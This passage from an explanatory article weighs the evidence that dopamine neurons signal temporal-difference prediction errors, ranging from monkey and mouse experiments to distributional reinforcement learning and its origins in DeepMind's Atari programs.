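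The first prediction was not very risky, because in the 1993 experiment the burst had already moved to the earlier light when the trigger light came at a fixed time. The second was riskier, because it required the neurons to react to the absence of something that had never itself been a reward.

### Fitting a theory to data that already exist

The data came first, and people who already had a theory then interpreted them. Montague and colleagues acknowledged that the monkey results were one of the main constraints on their choice of learning rule. When theorists choose a rule because it fits certain recordings, the fit cannot also count as a test of the rule. Here the fit is still some evidence, because the rule is simple and Sutton and Barto had fixed the formula before anyone made these recordings.

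But the formula left much room for adjustment. As the error moves from the reward to the light in the simulation, it spreads over the steps in between, and the recordings had shown no such spread. Montague and colleagues replied that small errors might not change a neuron's firing enough to be noticed. The variable trigger light needed another assumption. The model produces a positive error when that light comes early and a negative one when it comes late, and these should roughly cancel when averaged over many trials. But dopamine neurons fire only about 4.5 times a second at rest, so their firing can rise much further than it can fall. If the negative errors hardly show, the average looks like a burst. Both replies may well be right, but they made the theory harder to refute.

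The state representation gave the theorists even more freedom. According to the 1996 model, if juice comes earlier than usual, the neurons should burst at the new time and dip at the old one. By 1997, Schultz's laboratory had tried giving juice half a second early or late. The neurons burst at the new time in both cases, but they dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late. A monkey that has already had its juice seems to stop expecting it, while the model's chain of signals continues. Schultz and colleagues nonetheless wrote that the model accounted for these results. Montague and colleagues had warned that the dip after early juice depended on the details of the chain, so one can attribute the missing dip to the chain and keep the TD error. But if every such mismatch can be attributed to the chain, recordings of this kind will rarely count against the TD error.

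Even the ordinary description of the data draws on the theory. Calling a dip a response to "omitted" juice implies that something in the brain expected juice. The 1997 paper acknowledges that its account of the recordings "already incorporates the idea" that dopamine activity encodes expectations.

A popular theory can also affect which experiments scientists do next. Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025), in *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information*, write that a great many studies have shown how well dopamine responses fit TD learning. Far fewer, they say, have challenged its assumption that dopamine plays no part in learning about features of a reward unrelated to its value.

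Montague and colleagues also looked for evidence outside the monkey data. They gave their model a card game with two decks, A and B, in which the payoff from each deck depended on how often the player had recently chosen A. The best long-run strategy was to take about 80% of cards from A. The model settled at 30 to 41%, near the point where the two decks paid equally. In preliminary experiments, most people got stuck near that point too. This tested the rule on data that had not shaped it, but the test was weak because psychologists already knew that people and animals often divide their choices this way, and many different learning rules could produce that pattern.

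The dip is much harder than the burst to explain as a simple reaction to a stimulus. A burst at a light or a drop of juice might occur because the stimulus is bright, sweet or startling, but when the juice fails to come, there is nothing to react to. The neurons slow down at a particular moment more than half a second after the last event, so something in the brain must have stored what was due and when. Schultz's group drew this conclusion in 1993, when they still thought the neurons were mainly involved in attention, so they are very unlikely to have read TD learning into the result.

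The dip alone does not establish TD learning, because a Rescorla-Wagner learner with a clock added would also have a negative error when juice failed to come. But that learner would not produce the burst at the light, since its only errors are about the outcome. The case for TD learning therefore depends on finding both the burst and the dip in the same kind of neuron.

### Attention and wanting

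Schultz's group first interpreted the bursts as a response to anything important enough to catch the monkey's attention. Juice matters more to a monkey while it is learning a task than once it knows the task well, and the lights matter because they show where and when to move. On this view, dopamine neurons signal to the rest of the brain that something important has happened, and other neurons identify what it was.

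Several findings supported this reading. Dopamine neurons also burst at new sights and sounds that made the monkey turn to look, though usually only the first few times. Simple TD learning does not explain this, because a new sound has not yet predicted any reward. Monkeys with long practice at the 1992 task also showed much weaker bursts at the light, which makes sense if a routine signal stops being interesting. Under the TD model, the bursts may instead have weakened because an experienced monkey could tell roughly when the next light was coming.

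But the neurons fire less when an expected drop of juice fails to arrive. If they responded to whatever is important, they should produce a burst, because the missing juice is a surprising and important event. Puffs of air on the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth, which surely catch a monkey's attention, also failed to cause the usual bursts. These findings favour a signal that distinguishes better than expected from worse than expected, at least for rewards.

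The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson offered another account in the 1990s. They argued that dopamine gives a cue "incentive salience", which makes the animal want and pursue the reward it predicts. They distinguished this wanting from both pleasure and learning. In their experiments, rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the striatum still made the normal facial expressions of enjoyment at sweet tastes. The rats could also learn to dislike a taste that had made them ill, so dopamine was evidently not necessary for every kind of learning about rewards.

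The two accounts differ mainly in what a burst does. As a prediction error, it changes what the animal will expect next time, whereas as incentive salience it changes how strongly the animal is drawn to something now. The recordings could not settle this, because a light that predicts juice also makes a thirsty monkey want to act. The two roles are compatible, and the 1997 paper suggested that the same signal might both train predictions and directly influence the choice of action.

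## Experiments that tested the match

A neuron that fires a burst in response to a light that precedes juice may be signalling a prediction error, or it may respond to any cue that juice has often followed. Blocking can separate these explanations because juice follows a blocked cue as often as it follows an effective one.

*Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory* (Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz, 2001) reports a blocking experiment on two macaque monkeys. Juice followed picture A on a screen but not picture B. The experimenters then paired A with a new picture, X, and B with another, Y, and gave juice after both pairs. The monkeys already expected juice after A, but juice after B surprised them. Finally, they saw X and Y each on its own, without juice.

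| Response in the final test | Picture X (blocked) | Picture Y (not blocked) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent licking | 0 | 323 milliseconds |
| Neurons that burst at the picture | 16 of 85 | 55 of 85 |
| Neurons that slowed when no juice came | 1 of 85 | 30 of 85 |

The monkeys looked at all four pictures, so they had not missed X. When the experimenters first added the new pictures, 19 of 38 neurons fired a burst at the juice after B and Y, but only 9 did after A and X. The monkeys therefore learned about Y, the new picture that came before the larger dopamine response.

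Sixteen neurons did respond to the blocked picture, X. Waelti and colleagues thought X probably reminded the monkeys of pictures that predicted juice, since 13 of these neurons had also responded to B before juice followed it. A more important limit is that the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the same results as TD learning. The experiment also didn't show that bursts cause learning, only that the two occur together.

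### How closely the numbers fit

If dopamine neurons signal a prediction error, a larger error should produce a larger burst. Bayer and Glimcher (2005), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, tested this with two rhesus monkeys that earned water by choosing when to shift their gaze to a light. The monkeys got water only if they shifted their gaze within an unmarked time window, and they got more for shifting it later in that window. The window changed about every 100 trials, so the monkeys kept getting either more or less water than they had been getting.

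Bayer and Glimcher worked out which weighted sum of the current reward and the ten before it best predicted each neuron's firing. A learner that corrects its expectation by a fixed fraction α after each trial expects an average of past rewards, in which the latest ones count most. With α at 0.7, the value that fitted the recordings best, its error is

R₀ − 0.7R₁ − 0.21R₂ − 0.063R₃ − …

R₀ is the current reward, R₁ the one before it, and so on. The weights from the recordings had this shape, with a large positive weight for the current reward and negative weights that shrank for older rewards. Past and present rewards affected the firing of 44 of the 50 neurons, though on average they explained only 29% of the variation in a neuron's firing.

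The neurons' firing stopped tracking the error when the reward was much smaller than expected, because they had fallen silent and could not fire any less for a larger error. Bayer and Glimcher suggested that another system, perhaps one that uses serotonin, might signal bad outcomes. They also cautioned that most of the large negative errors came from trials with no water at all, which might be a special case, and that the timing of a neuron's impulses could carry information that a simple count misses.

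The monkeys apparently did not use this signal to time their eye movements, because the error on one trial did not predict how they changed their timing on the next.

The formula above contains no prediction of later rewards, so it does not distinguish TD learning from the Rescorla-Wagner rule. A later experiment came closer to distinguishing them, using a task in which monkeys could earn several rewards over a series of steps. Their dopamine neurons responded to the difference between the sum of the rewards still to come and the earlier prediction of that sum, according to *Updating dopamine reward signals*. A learner that predicts only the next outcome would not produce this pattern.

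### Adding and removing dopamine bursts

To show that a burst causes learning, experimenters have to produce or prevent bursts themselves. *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a review of the field, explains that they long lacked a precise enough way to do this. Optogenetics provided one. A virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into one type of neuron, and light from an optical fibre then switches those neurons on or off within a fraction of a second.

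In 2013, Steinberg and co-workers used optogenetics to prevent blocking in rats. They added a new cue to one that already predicted a reward, and activated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area when the reward arrived. The rats then learned about the new cue, which they would normally have ignored. Starkweather and Uchida (2021), in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, describe this experiment and a related one by Keiflin and co-workers. A larger reward normally prevents blocking, just as a stronger shock did in Kamin's experiments. Keiflin's group stimulated dopamine neurons without changing the reward, and the animals learned as if the reward had grown.

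Pauses in dopamine firing can also drive learning. Chang and co-workers trained rats to expect three food pellets after each of two cues, then presented both cues together with six pellets. The rats got what they expected, so they should have learned nothing new. But when the experimenters suppressed dopamine neurons while the rats ate the last three pellets, the rats later responded less to one of the cues, as expected if the suppression acted as an artificial negative prediction error. They still responded to the other cue, which the experimenters had kept presenting alone with its three pellets.

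These results help to separate learning from wanting, which the monkey recordings could not do. The rats' responses to the cues changed in tests after the stimulation had ended, so a brief rise in wanting cannot fully explain the change. In another experiment that Starkweather and Uchida describe, turning dopamine neurons on or off during the outcome changed an animal's later choices, but doing so before the outcome did not.

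Monkeys' dopamine neurons came to respond more strongly to a picture that preceded both juice and optogenetic stimulation than to one that preceded juice alone, according to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*. Within about 25 repetitions, the monkeys also came to prefer the picture that preceded both.

However, rats will work to get their dopamine neurons stimulated, so the stimulation in these experiments may have been an extra reward, which would also surprise the animal and undo blocking. The experiments show that dopamine can drive learning, but not what the natural burst at a cue represents.

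### Error or value

The burst at a cue could be a TD error or the value that the cue has acquired, since both are low before the cue and rise when it appears. In 2020, Maes and co-workers distinguished the two possibilities with a form of blocking in which the cues come one after the other. In *The serial blocking effect* (2019), Mahmud, Petrov and colleagues had developed a similar design to test TD learning.

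The animals first learned that cue A led to a reward. In the next stage, A came on for several seconds, followed by a new cue, X, and then the same reward. Because A already predicted the reward, the animals would normally learn little about X, an effect called blocking. Maes's group suppressed dopamine neurons at the start of A. If the burst at A is the prediction of reward, suppressing it should make the reward a surprise, and the animals should learn about X. If the burst is a TD error, the value of A is stored elsewhere and survives, so the animals should still expect the reward and learn little about X. Blocking persisted, which is consistent with the burst being a TD error.

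Starkweather and Uchida found the design compelling but pointed out two weaknesses. The suppression was brief, so a value signal might have recovered before X appeared. Maes's group did not record dopamine activity, so they could not be sure how the suppression had affected it.

*Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* reports a second experiment by the same group that makes the result more convincing. Rats learned that a tone meant food, and then a light came on before the tone. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine neurons as the light gave way to the tone, the rats learned less about the light. TD learning predicts both results, because the error at a cue changes the value of whatever came before it but does not represent the cue's own value.

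It is less clear what the rats learned about the light. The light may have acquired value, as TD learning assumes, or it may only have reminded them of the tone. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020) found that stimulating dopamine neurons made rats connect events without giving the cues value.

### Dopamine that rises on the way to a reward

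When a rat runs towards food, the dopamine in its nucleus accumbens often rises steadily along the way. These ramps looked like a problem for the TD account, because a trained TD learner should have no errors on a familiar route, even though value rises as the food gets closer. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the food is worth 1. A place one step from the food then has a value of 0.9, and a place two steps away has a value of 0.81. The error on moving from the farther place to the nearer one is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. *Tamping Ramping* discusses several possible explanations for the ramps.

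In 2020, Kim and co-workers tested whether the ramps follow value itself or the change in value. They trained mice to move towards a reward in a virtual-reality corridor, then sometimes changed the speed of the scenery or teleported them forward.

Teleporting a mouse helps to show whether dopamine tracks value or the change in value, because both can ramp up as the mouse moves normally. For example, if six positions in a row have values of 10, 11, 13, 16, 20 and 25, and there is no discounting, the value rises by 1, 2, 3, 4 and then 5 as the mouse moves along them. If the mouse jumps from the position worth 11 to the one worth 20, the activity of a neuron that tracks value would step up and keep climbing, while the activity of one that tracks the change would jump to 9, then drop to 5 at the next step. Kim's group saw this kind of brief spike. Dopamine also rose more when the scenery moved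 faster, even though the mice passed through the same positions. Both results support the idea that dopamine tracks the change in value.

But this does not explain why the ramp remains after training, when learning should have removed the errors that the change in value produces. The errors may persist because the animal is never quite sure where it is. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error*, a TD model reproduced both the bursts and the ramps that dopamine neurons showed in another virtual corridor. The rival ANCCR model explains the ramps differently, based on the finding in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* that they appeared only when the gaps between trials were short.

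*Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* reported that dopamine ramps in rats depended on the value of each place in a maze with changing rewards. After a reward, value spread gradually back along the path the rat had taken, which the simplest form of TD learning can explain. That form doesn't explain why values elsewhere in the maze also changed. The rat apparently used a mental map to work out what the reward meant for other routes.

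### Does the burst move back from the reward to the cue?

Temporal-difference learning predicts that the error moves gradually from the reward to the cue, but the Rescorla-Wagner rule does not. Montague and colleagues saw this movement in their simulation but not in the monkey recordings.

In 2005, Pan and co-workers looked in rats for the gradual movement of the dopamine response from reward to cue and did not find it either. Neurons began to respond to the cue while they still responded to the reward. Pan's group kept TD learning but raised Sutton's factor λ, which gave the learner a longer memory, or trace, so that each error also corrected older predictions.

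In the earlier example with a light, a delay and a reward of 1, the first reward raises only the value of the delay, by 0.5, if λ is 0. If λ is 0.9, the first reward also raises the value of the light, by 0.45, so the errors on the second trial are quite different.

| Errors on trial 2 | When the light comes on | On entering the delay | At the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| λ = 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

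With the longer trace, the burst appears at the light almost as soon as training begins, and very little of it has to move back through the delay between light and reward. Pan's group matched their recordings using a long trace and a low learning rate. The low learning rate keeps the response to the reward from disappearing too soon.

In *PVLV*, O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues (2007) replaced TD learning with a model named after its two parts, "primary value" and "learned value". The primary-value system uses the Rescorla-Wagner rule to learn when a reward is due, and it cancels the burst at that time. The learned-value system connects cues with reward and produces the burst at the cue. It learns only when a reward is present or due, so it keeps what it has learned even though no food arrives the moment the cue appears.

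In this model, the burst at the cue grows in place, without anything moving through the delay, but the brain must keep the cue in memory until the reward comes. O'Reilly and colleagues thought that a chain of predictions would be too fragile for everyday life. A dog learns that the jingle of its leash means a walk, even though its owner may first turn off the television or check email. If the events in between vary, value does not pass back easily along the chain.

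PVLV also predicts that animals will learn poorly, if at all, when a chain of three or more cues leads to the reward. TD learning has no such limit. O'Reilly and colleagues found only two relevant references, which suggested that this kind of learning was weak or absent.

Mouse experiments later gave some support to the two-system idea. Dopamine responses to expected water shrank within a single session, while responses to the odour that predicted it took weeks to develop, according to *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*. In simple TD models, these changes should happen together.

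Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) argued indirectly for the other side in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*. When a cue leads to reward on a random half of trials, the learner keeps making positive and negative errors, and both move back towards the cue. Because the negative errors hardly show in the neurons' firing, average firing over many trials should rise gradually towards the time of the reward. Another group had recorded such a rise and interpreted it as a signal of uncertainty. Niv and colleagues thought it might come from moving errors instead, although an average cannot show whether anything moved on a single trial.

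In *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020) finally observed the movement itself in mice. They trained mice with no experience of such tasks to expect water after an odour, and measured dopamine in the lower striatum using a protein that glows when dopamine binds to it. Early in training, dopamine rose mostly towards the end of the delay between odour and water. The peak then moved towards the odour by about 4 milliseconds per trial, and it did so in every mouse.

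The same laboratory had missed this shift in an earlier experiment. This time Amo and colleagues used a longer delay, so the peak had further to travel, and examined each animal separately because the speed of the shift varied. The glowing protein's slow response also helped, because it adds up small errors spread over time that a recording of single impulses might miss. Their simulations suggest that this slowness did not create a false shift. When they applied the same slowing to a simulated learner that waits for the final outcome, its errors did not move.

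The result also held in mice already trained on the task. Their peak moved even faster when a familiar odour that had never led to water began to do so. The shift was harder to see with a completely new odour, because trained mice had a burst as soon as they smelled it. The new odour probably resembled ones that had led to water. A later peak still moved earlier, but it would be easy to miss by measuring only the largest peak. Licking does not explain the shift, since licking peaked almost a second after dopamine did and its peak did not move in the same way.

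*A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses*, the journal version by Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022), reports the shift in both dopamine cell activity and dopamine release. The shift is good evidence for bootstrapping, because PVLV and other models that connect the reward directly with the cue do not predict it. Its absence would not have refuted TD learning, however, because a high λ can make the shift too small to notice.

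### A circuit that computes the difference

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, found a circuit in mice that subtracts one moment's value from the next to get a TD error. The experiments above had not shown how the brain does this.

The experimenters first replaced the usual reward with optogenetic stimulation. Mice smelled one of two odours, and one odour was usually followed by stimulation of dopamine fibres in the outer part of the nucleus accumbens. Over days of training, five mice developed a dopamine response to that odour and a dip when the stimulation did not follow. The response to the stimulation itself was also smaller when the odour had predicted it.

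Most neurons in the striatum carry one of two kinds of dopamine receptor, D1 or D2. The training made only the neurons with D1 receptors respond more strongly to the odour that predicted stimulation. These neurons did not respond to the dopamine itself, so their activity resembled a prediction of reward rather than a reaction to it.

Campbell and colleagues then stimulated D1 neurons directly in mice that had not learned the task. They used seven patterns of light pulses and measured the dopamine response. Some patterns were steady trains at different rates, and others sped up or slowed down. If D1 activity represents value and the circuit computes a TD error, each pattern should produce a predictable dopamine response.

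The dopamine responses matched these predictions. A steady train of pulses caused a burst when it started and a dip when it stopped, and a faster train made both larger. When the pulses sped up gradually and then stopped, the main response was a dip at the end. When they started fast and slowed down, dopamine rose sharply and then stayed low.

A simple filter, which weights each recent moment of input and adds up the results, could describe the whole relation. It gave a positive weight to the most recent D1 activity and a negative weight to slightly earlier activity, so it subtracted past input from present input. TD learning does the same when it computes γV(t+1) − V(t). The table shows how this subtraction changes a signal that switches on for three steps and then off.

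| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from D1 neurons | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with γ = 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Output with γ = 0.9 | 0 | 9 | −1 | −1 | −10 | 0 |

With γ at 1, the output is the change in the input, which is zero while the input stays level. With γ below 1, the negative part is stronger than the positive part, so the output stays slightly below zero while the input is level. Dopamine stayed below its resting level during long trains of pulses, and it fell further when the pulses were faster. The circuit therefore fits a TD error better than a simple measure of change.

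The balance between the positive and negative parts also gives an estimate of γ. Campbell and colleagues calculated about 0.53 per second, which would make a reward one second away worth roughly half as much as one now. An earlier study of mice waiting for rewards had estimated 0.56, but another had found about 0.9.

How the circuit produces the positive part is still unclear. Activating D1 neurons made dopamine neurons fire a burst within a tenth of a second, even though D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to and so should have made dopamine neurons fire less. Most likely, D1 neurons also inhibit other cells that normally inhibit dopamine neurons. The negative part would then come from a slower or more direct route.

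Campbell and colleagues also tested the circuit with real water, because stimulating many D1 neurons at once does not reproduce normal brain activity. They trained mice to expect water after an odour, then used a drug to silence the outer nucleus accumbens. Dopamine neurons responded less to the odour and much more to the water it predicted, but their response to unexpected water did not change. The mice seemed to have lost part of their prediction, as expected if this area supplies the value from which dopamine neurons compute the error.

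Campbell and colleagues call the circuit hardwired because it worked before any training. But the mice were adults, so ordinary experience could have helped tune it. The learned responses to the odour and to missing stimulation were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water, possibly because the experimenters stimulated only a small area on one side of the brain.

Other researchers who commented in Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, saw the result as support for TD learning but not as conclusive. Vijay Mohan Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, said the findings do not completely rule out that model, since it also compares the present with the recent past. Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton, noted that nobody yet knows how the brain determines a reward's value in the first place.

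The evidence about behaviour is weaker. Campbell and colleagues used videos of the mice's faces to judge what the animals had learned, and found that the faces moved more after the odour that predicted stimulation. Kauê Costa, a psychologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, said the case would be stronger if the stimulation changed what the animals chose to do. Some mice developed the new dopamine responses without any detectable change in their movements, so it is unclear how much of a mouse's behaviour this circuit controls.

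## Distributional coding, found in machines first and then in mice

The TD learners described so far store one number for each situation, the average of the rewards that might follow. They therefore give the same value to a guaranteed reward of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10, although an animal that needs at least 4 to survive the night should prefer the guaranteed 5. In 2017, three researchers at the AI company DeepMind made a program better at video games by using distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole range of possible rewards. Two of them later helped find signs of a similar code in the dopamine neurons of mice.

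### Better scores on Atari games

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, tested their program, C51, on Atari 2600 games. Earlier programs of this type used a large neural network to estimate a single value for each possible move. C51 estimated a probability for each of 51 levels of total future reward. It still chose the move with the highest average, so any gain had to come from what the network learned while learning to predict the probabilities, not from more care about risk.

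Researchers usually score these games relative to a human player, whose result counts as 100%. C51's median score was 178% and its mean was 701%, both higher than those of comparable programs at the time. The three had first published a mean of 1010%, but some sessions of one game, Atlantis, had run past the usual 30-minute limit. The corrected Atlantis score was still 5,199%, which pulls up the mean, so the median is the better guide. Later in 2017, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, by Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, described a more flexible version that did significantly better than C51.

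It was less clear why the method worked. Bellemare and his co-authors had suggested that predicting many things about future reward teaches a network more about the game than predicting only an average. They also thought the form of the predictions might make training more stable. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) pointed out that the method had little theory behind it and that nearly all the evidence came from large neural networks, so simpler learners might not benefit.

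In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) found some support for the first explanation. They trained an ordinary program and a distributional one on Ms. Pac-Man, then tried to reconstruct the screen from the last layer of each network. The distributional network gave a much better reconstruction, so it had kept more information about the game.

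### Learning at different rates from good and bad surprises

Ordinary TD learning needs only one change to produce a distribution. An ordinary learner corrects its prediction by the same fraction of the error whether the error is positive or negative. A distributional learner has many predictors, and each has one learning rate for positive errors, α⁺, and another for negative errors, α⁻. Let t be the positive rate as a share of the sum of the two, α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻).

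Suppose the reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance, and a predictor currently expects v. When 10 arrives, the error is 10 − v and the prediction rises by α⁺ × (10 − v). When nothing arrives, the error is −v and the prediction falls by α⁻ × v. The prediction settles, on average, where the rises and falls balance:

α⁺ × (10 − v) = α⁻ × v

Solving for v gives 10 × α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻), which is 10t. A predictor with t = 0.2 settles at 2, and one with t = 0.8 settles at 8. When t is 0.5, positive and negative errors count equally and the predictor settles at the average, 5. The same calculation works for other rewards.

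| Reward | Prediction with t = 0.2 | Prediction with t = 0.5 | Prediction with t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 every time | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 on half of trials, otherwise 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 on 90% of trials, otherwise 0 | 6.9 | 9 | 9.7 |
| 10 on 10% of trials, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.1 |

If the reward is always 5, all the predictors settle on 5, because at that value there are no errors left to weight differently. If the reward varies, they settle on different values, and the gaps between those values reflect how widely the rewards are spread. With enough predictors, one can work out the shape of the distribution. Researchers call predictors with a high t "optimistic" and those with a low t "pessimistic", though even the most optimistic one never predicts more than the largest possible reward.

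Statisticians call these settled predictions expectiles. They generalize the average as percentiles generalize the median. The 2017 program from Dabney and Rowland's group instead used percentiles, or quantiles. A predictor learns a quantile if it responds mainly to whether a reward was above or below its prediction, rather than to the size of the difference.

The method also works for chains of events. A distributional learner still bootstraps, but it has many predictions for the next situation, so it picks one at random each time it corrects a prediction for the present one. Over many visits, the whole range of predictions passes back to the earlier situation.

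### Reversal points in forty neurons

If the brain learns in this way, the same reward should produce a positive error in some dopamine neurons and a negative error in others. A reward of 5 gives an error of +3 when the prediction is 2, and −3 when the prediction is 8. A neuron's reversal point, the reward size at which its response changes from a dip to a burst, should therefore show how much reward its predictor had predicted. Under the ordinary theory, all the neurons should have the same reversal point.

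Dabney and colleagues looked for differences between neurons in existing recordings from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. The recordings covered 40 neurons in five mice, and the laboratory had used flashes of light to confirm that the neurons released dopamine. The mice received one of seven amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. Some neurons had reversal points between the two smallest rewards, and others between the two largest. When the reward was 5 microlitres, 13 neurons fired significantly above their resting rate and 10 significantly below it. In the mouse with the most recorded neurons, 6 of 16 were above and 5 below, so the variety did not come only from pooling different animals.

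The distributional model also predicts that optimistic neurons will respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones. To check this, Dabney's group measured how steeply each neuron's firing rose above its reversal point and fell below it, and used these slopes to calculate t. Neurons with a higher t did have higher reversal points. The researchers calculated t from half of the trials and the reversal points from the other half, so that a chance error in one measurement could not affect the other.

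A second set of recordings, from 31 neurons, used the uncertain rewards in the table. One odour meant a 10% chance of a fixed reward, another 50% and a third 90%. The value a predictor gives the 50% odour lies about a quarter of the way from its value for the 10% odour to its value for the 90% odour if t = 0.2, and about three quarters of the way if t = 0.8. Ten neurons were significantly more optimistic than average about the 50% odour and nine were more pessimistic. Chance alone would make about three neurons look unusual in either direction. Nearby neurons that release the inhibitory messenger GABA varied in the same way. These neurons probably supply the prediction that dopamine neurons subtract from the reward.

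Finally, Dabney and colleagues tried to recover the distribution of rewards from the neurons. They treated each reversal point as an expectile and searched for the distribution that would produce the whole set. The result had several peaks, much like the real distribution. The same procedure failed to recover the shape from a simulated ordinary TD learner.

Earlier researchers had seen some of this variety but usually treated it as measurement error or as a problem for the prediction-error theory. One of the first studies of dopamine and reward probability mentioned it in a footnote.

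### Other reasons why neurons might differ

Neurons could have different reversal points for reasons unrelated to a distribution. Random noise is an unlikely explanation, because the reversal points in one half of the trials predicted those in the other half, with a correlation of 0.58. Some neurons might instead have a constant bias towards firing more or less, but when Dabney and colleagues simulated this, the relationship between t and reversal point was the opposite of the one in the mice. They also simulated neurons that shared a single prediction but had different slopes. These neurons could appear to have different reversal points, but the simulation did not reproduce the relationship with t.

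The relationship could also be an artefact of the analysis. Dopamine neurons' responses grow more slowly as rewards get larger, and fitting straight lines to such a curve can create a false correlation. The correlation remained when the researchers fitted curves instead, which makes this explanation less likely.

*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* explains the unequal slopes by normalization, in which a neuron's response flattens as the reward gets larger. If this flattening differs between neurons, they will weight good and bad surprises differently. The paper proposes normalization as a way for the brain to produce a distributional code, so it does not contradict Dabney's group. But the slopes could then be a by-product of how neurons handle large signals.

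Dopamine neurons in a sample may also vary partly because they have different functions and send their fibres to different places. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* compared mouse neurons that probably send their fibres to different parts of the striatum. In its simulations, the neurons supplying two of these areas estimated value more accurately as separate groups than all the neurons did together.

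A stronger test is to change the spread of the rewards and see whether the reversal points move. Dabney's group had predicted that neurons would keep their order, from most pessimistic to most optimistic, when the distribution changed. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues recorded 43 dopamine neurons in six mice (*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, 2025). One odour predicted a fixed amount of water and another predicted a varying amount with the same average, both after three seconds. *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Sousa's doctoral thesis, includes this experiment and reports that the reversal points were more widely spread for the varying reward and that the neurons kept their order. A constant bias would have produced the same spread for both odours, so this result is better evidence for distributional learning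 than the variety of reversal points alone.

The evidence so far concerns differences in firing, which need not cause differences in learning. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* found that in monkeys, neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, an area at the front of the brain, did differ consistently in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors. These neurons also showed the relationship between t and reversal point that Dabney's group had found in mice.

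### Two kinds of neuron in the striatum

Dopamine neurons signal errors, so the predictions themselves must be elsewhere, most likely in the striatum. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked for them there in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*. They trained mice on six odours, of which two predicted no water, two predicted exactly 4 microlitres, and two predicted either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal chance. The mice licked equally in anticipation of the fixed and the varying reward, and their faces and pupils did not differ reliably between the two, so movement and preference were unlikely to explain a difference in brain activity.

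Lowet and colleagues recorded 13,997 neurons in the striatum of 12 mice. Patterns of activity were more alike for two odours with the same reward distribution than for two with the same average reward but different spreads. A program trained to distinguish a fixed-reward odour from a varying-reward odour could also distinguish the other such pair at better than chance. The evidence from single neurons was weaker, because fewer of them tracked the spread than would be expected from their preferences for particular odours alone. The case for distributional coding therefore depends on patterns across many neurons.

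The striatum's D1 and D2 neurons could serve as optimistic and pessimistic predictors, because D1 neurons strengthen their connections mostly after positive errors and D2 neurons mostly after negative ones. In the model Lowet's group proposed, D1 neurons therefore learn the upper part of the reward distribution and D2 neurons the lower part. D2 activity falls as the predicted reward rises.

The odours make this easy to check. For a reward of 2 or 6, a predictor with t = 0.8 settles at 5.2 and one with t = 0.2 settles at 2.8, while both settle at 4 for the fixed reward. The response to no reward should therefore differ more from the response to the varying reward than from the response to the fixed reward in D1 neurons, and less in D2 neurons. Lowet and colleagues measured the activity of 945 D1 neurons and 1,106 D2 neurons, in four mice each, and found both patterns. They also used light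 to switch these neurons on or off while mice waited for water. Their model predicted the resulting changes in licking better than most other versions of a distributional code, though a very similar model based on quantiles did about as well.

These results do not show that the *dopamine* neurons need to differ. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* describes a model in which the brain adds the D1 and D2 predictions and sends one error back to both. D1 neurons still become optimistic and D2 neurons pessimistic, because they learn differently from the same signal. In the model from Lowet's group, the errors stay in separate channels, so particular dopamine neurons must connect with particular predictors in a loop. Researchers have not yet shown that such loops exist.

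In five mice, Lowet and colleagues used a toxin to destroy dopamine fibres on one side of the lower striatum before training. Neurons on the damaged side still distinguished rewarded from unrewarded odours, but they separated fixed from varying rewards less well. This suggests that the brain needs dopamine to learn the spread of rewards. It also raises a problem for ordinary TD learning, which should need dopamine just as much to learn the average. The toxin may have left some dopamine neurons alive, or the healthy side may have supplied the average through the cortex. Lowet's group also considered a more radical explanation, that the brain can learn average value without dopamine.

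### Several discount rates at once

A single value also mixes up the size of a reward with its delay. Suppose a learner discounts rewards by half for every second of waiting. A reward of 2 in one second is then worth 1 now, and so is a reward of 8 in three seconds. A second learner with a discount factor of 0.9 values these rewards at 1.8 and about 5.8. The second learner's value divided by the first's depends only on the delay. It is 1.8 for a reward one second away and 1.8³, or about 5.8, for a reward three seconds away. Two discount rates are therefore enough to work out when a single reward will come, and more rates can reveal a series of rewards.

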